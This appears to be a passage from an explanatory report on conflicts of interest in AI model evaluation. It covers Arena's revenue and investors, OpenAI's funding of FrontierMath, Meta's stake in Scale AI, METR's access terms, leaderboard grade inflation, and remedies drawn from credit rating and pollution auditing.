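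Arena announced in *$100M in eight months* that its annualised revenue had passed $100 million by June 2026. This figure projects current sales over a year, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the income depends on how much customers use the service and isn't recurring. The research firm Sacra infers from the rapid growth that most of the early revenue came from a few large customers. If ten customers of equal size provided the full $100 million, losing one would cost Arena $10 million a year.

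Arena has also raised $450 million from investors in three rounds. The first came when the platform relaunched as a company, which LMArena announced in 2025. Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026) and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) describe the other two.

| Round | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, 2025 | $100 million | – | Andreessen Horowitz, UC Investments |
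| Series A, January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Felicis, UC Investments |
| Series B, October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures |

Some of these firms have also invested in developers that Arena ranks. Khosla Ventures backed OpenAI, Lightspeed backed Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz backed Mistral. A fund with shares in both a developer and Arena could gain from a flattering rank, but its Arena shares would lose value if a scandal made people stop trusting the rankings.

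When it launched the paid service, LMArena promised to evaluate all models by the same method, with no preferential treatment, and to keep the public leaderboard free. It also promised to reserve a sizable share of its testing for public and open-source models, keep publishing important datasets, and offer flexible prices to nonprofits. Its founders had earlier written that commercial sustainability should "never come at the cost of community trust or great science". In February 2026, Arena started a programme that funds independent research on evaluation, although researchers who depend on its money might hesitate to criticise it.

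### Does paying Arena affect a model's rank?

There is no public evidence that a developer can buy a better rank. Voting is blind and Arena's ranking code is public, so favouritism would be harder to arrange than in a credit agency, where analysts decide the grade. Outsiders could still miss some kinds of favouritism because they don't have all the votes. They can't fully check, for instance, which votes Arena filtered out or which opponents it chose for each model.

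Paying customers may rise in the rankings even if Arena doesn't favour them, because they learn what its users like and can train their next model accordingly. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on more Arena data greatly improved a model's results on Arena-style requests. A rival that bought no evaluations might fall behind, or feel that it had to buy them too.

The way Arena charges may also affect its rules. Its fees grow with the number of votes and battles, whether or not the result is good, which removes one reason to inflate scores. But Arena earns more when developers test more, so limiting private variants could reduce its revenue. Revenue can't explain why Arena originally had no limit, since it had already run more than 300 tests of unreleased models by April 2025, before it had a paid product, but it could now be a reason not to add one.

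A researcher could compare developers that became customers with those that didn't. If customers' models gained more on Arena than on tests that Arena doesn't run, this would suggest that paying helps, though the cause could be favouritism or better feedback. The comparison would require knowing who the customers are and when they started paying, and Arena has named only a few. The early rankings don't show whether paying helps either, because it's unclear whether the leader was a customer. Anthropic came first in September 2026 and isn't one of the three laboratories named in the press release, but that list may be incomplete.

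### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer can also pay for the test itself. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI did not disclose until around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

Epoch AI said in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025) that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the questions. OpenAI could see the questions and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was holding back. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing it earlier, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.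 He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and reported a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own earlier result. The released model was a different version, OpenAI's earlier test may have used much more computing power, and the set of questions had changed, so the lower score isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The episode counts against the idea that a funder simply controls the rater, because Epoch AI published a disappointing result for the company that had funded the test.

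Even without training on the questions, the funder could see which kinds of problem its models failed on, an advantage its rivals did not have.

### Shareholders and early access

In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which sells training data and runs the SEAL leaderboards. Scale said it would remain independent, but some of Meta's competitors cut back their work with it, partly because they feared Meta might learn about their plans. A developer with this fear may also refuse to submit unreleased models for rating, so a conflict of interest can make a leaderboard less complete even if its scores are unbiased.

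Other evaluators take no payment but need developers to give them access. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether models could do dangerous things on their own, accepts free model access and computing credits from developers but no fees for its evaluations. *Details about METR's Evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) discloses that METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. Readers could therefore allow for the restriction, but they couldn't know what the report might have contained without it.

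Early access lets an evaluator publish on launch day, when interest is highest, but the developer can withdraw it without giving a reason. An evaluator that buys access to the released model like any other customer is more independent, but its warnings come after people have started using the model.

### Have AI grades inflated?

Arena's scores alone can't show whether grades have inflated, because they measure models only against each other. If every model improved equally, or became equally less safe, the scores could stay the same.

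Comparisons of models over time depend on chains of votes. Suppose each year's best model leads the previous year's by 70 points, and so wins 60% of the votes between them. After three years the newest model is 210 points above the oldest, and Arena's formula predicts that it would win 77% of the votes between those two. But voters may rarely have compared them directly. If people who did preferred the newest only 65% of the time, the ratings would overstate the progress by about 100 points. This could happen if each year's model was tuned to that year's voters.

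Rising scores on a fixed test can reflect real progress, but once most models score near the maximum, the test can barely measure further improvement. An A for nearly every model may then be accurate but give developers no reason to improve further. When an evaluator replaces the test to distinguish between models again, scores usually fall, as they did with the revised AA-Omniscience.

Safety grades can also change when a rater changes the reference it compares models with. In the earlier AILuminate example, where the reference gives 240 violating answers, a model with 100 gets a Very Good. If MLCommons adopted a safer reference with 120 violating answers, the same model would drop to Good. A less safe reference would raise grades without making any model safer.

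So far, the most visible changes in criteria have pushed grades down. The Foundation Model Transparency Index fell by 18 points after its criteria were rewritten, and in the latest AI Safety Index more companies' grades fell than rose. Neither is evidence that AI raters have been giving in to the companies they rate. There is better evidence that developers have inflated scores through selective testing, lucky results and special setups, which work even when the rater is honest.

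### Telling progress from inflation

When a test changes, the simplest check is to run some old models on the new version. Suppose an old model scored 60 on the old test and 45 on the new one, where its successor scores 55. The published score has dropped from 60 to 55, but the successor is ten points better on the same questions. The evaluator should also run new models on the old test, in case the revision favours them.

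Arena could keep a few retired models in its battles for the same purpose. It would need enough votes between the oldest and newest models to check its chains, and users would get some of the worse answers that Arena tries to avoid showing them.

An evaluator that suspects inflation can also give leading models unpublished questions that are as hard as those on the old test. If the models do much worse on these than on the old test, they have probably learned to do well on that test in particular.

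The best check for grade inflation would compare grades with later events. Economists can tell whether AAA bonds have become riskier by counting defaults. For AI safety, a rater could record how often models with each grade later cause serious incidents, adjusting for how many people use them and for what purposes. But serious incidents are rare, and reporting is patchy. Until the data improves, raters could use the cost of getting past a model's safeguards, which FAR.AI already measures. If models with the top grade became cheaper to attack over the years, the grade would have inflated.

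### Which remedies would work?

*User and public funding.* If users pay, developers lose some of their influence over the rater. Arena already gets some money from business customers, though its announcements don't give their share of revenue. But ratings are easy to copy, so most users will wait for someone else to pay. Public funding avoids this problem, but a government may want its own country's companies to do well.

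In 2008, the three largest credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for reviewing mortgage products even if the seller then chose another agency. Fees that don't depend on the result make it more expensive to shop for a good grade, but the rater still wants repeat business. Suppose the next contract is worth 100, and a client is 90% likely to return after a good grade but only 60% likely after a bad one. A bad grade then costs the rater 30 in expected fees, even though the current fee is fixed.

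*Random assignment* has the strongest evidence. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a random half, auditors were assigned at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants responded by cutting their pollution.

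The experiment shows that changing how raters work can change how much effort the rated companies make, but not which of the changes mattered most. Assigning raters at random would be harder for AI, because few organisations can test for serious biological or cyber risks. In 2010, Congress asked US regulators to consider a similar system for complex financial products. They studied the idea but didn't adopt it.

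*Published conflicts.* Disclosure takes little effort, and Willison has proposed that Arena add a footnote beside the leading model with the number of variants its developer tested and their scores. Arena could also disclose whether the developer is a customer. But readers may not know how much to discount a score. In laboratory experiments reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers who had to disclose a conflict gave more biased advice, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough.

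In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, proposed minimum conditions for evaluators that cover access to models, contingent pay and recusal, according to Dave and colleagues. Guaranteed access would make it harder for a developer to punish a critical evaluator. A ban on contingent pay would stop a developer from paying more for a good result, and recusal would keep people with personal or financial ties out of a particular evaluation. Evaluators would still want to be hired again, so the conditions would work better if someone other than the developer chose and paid the evaluator.
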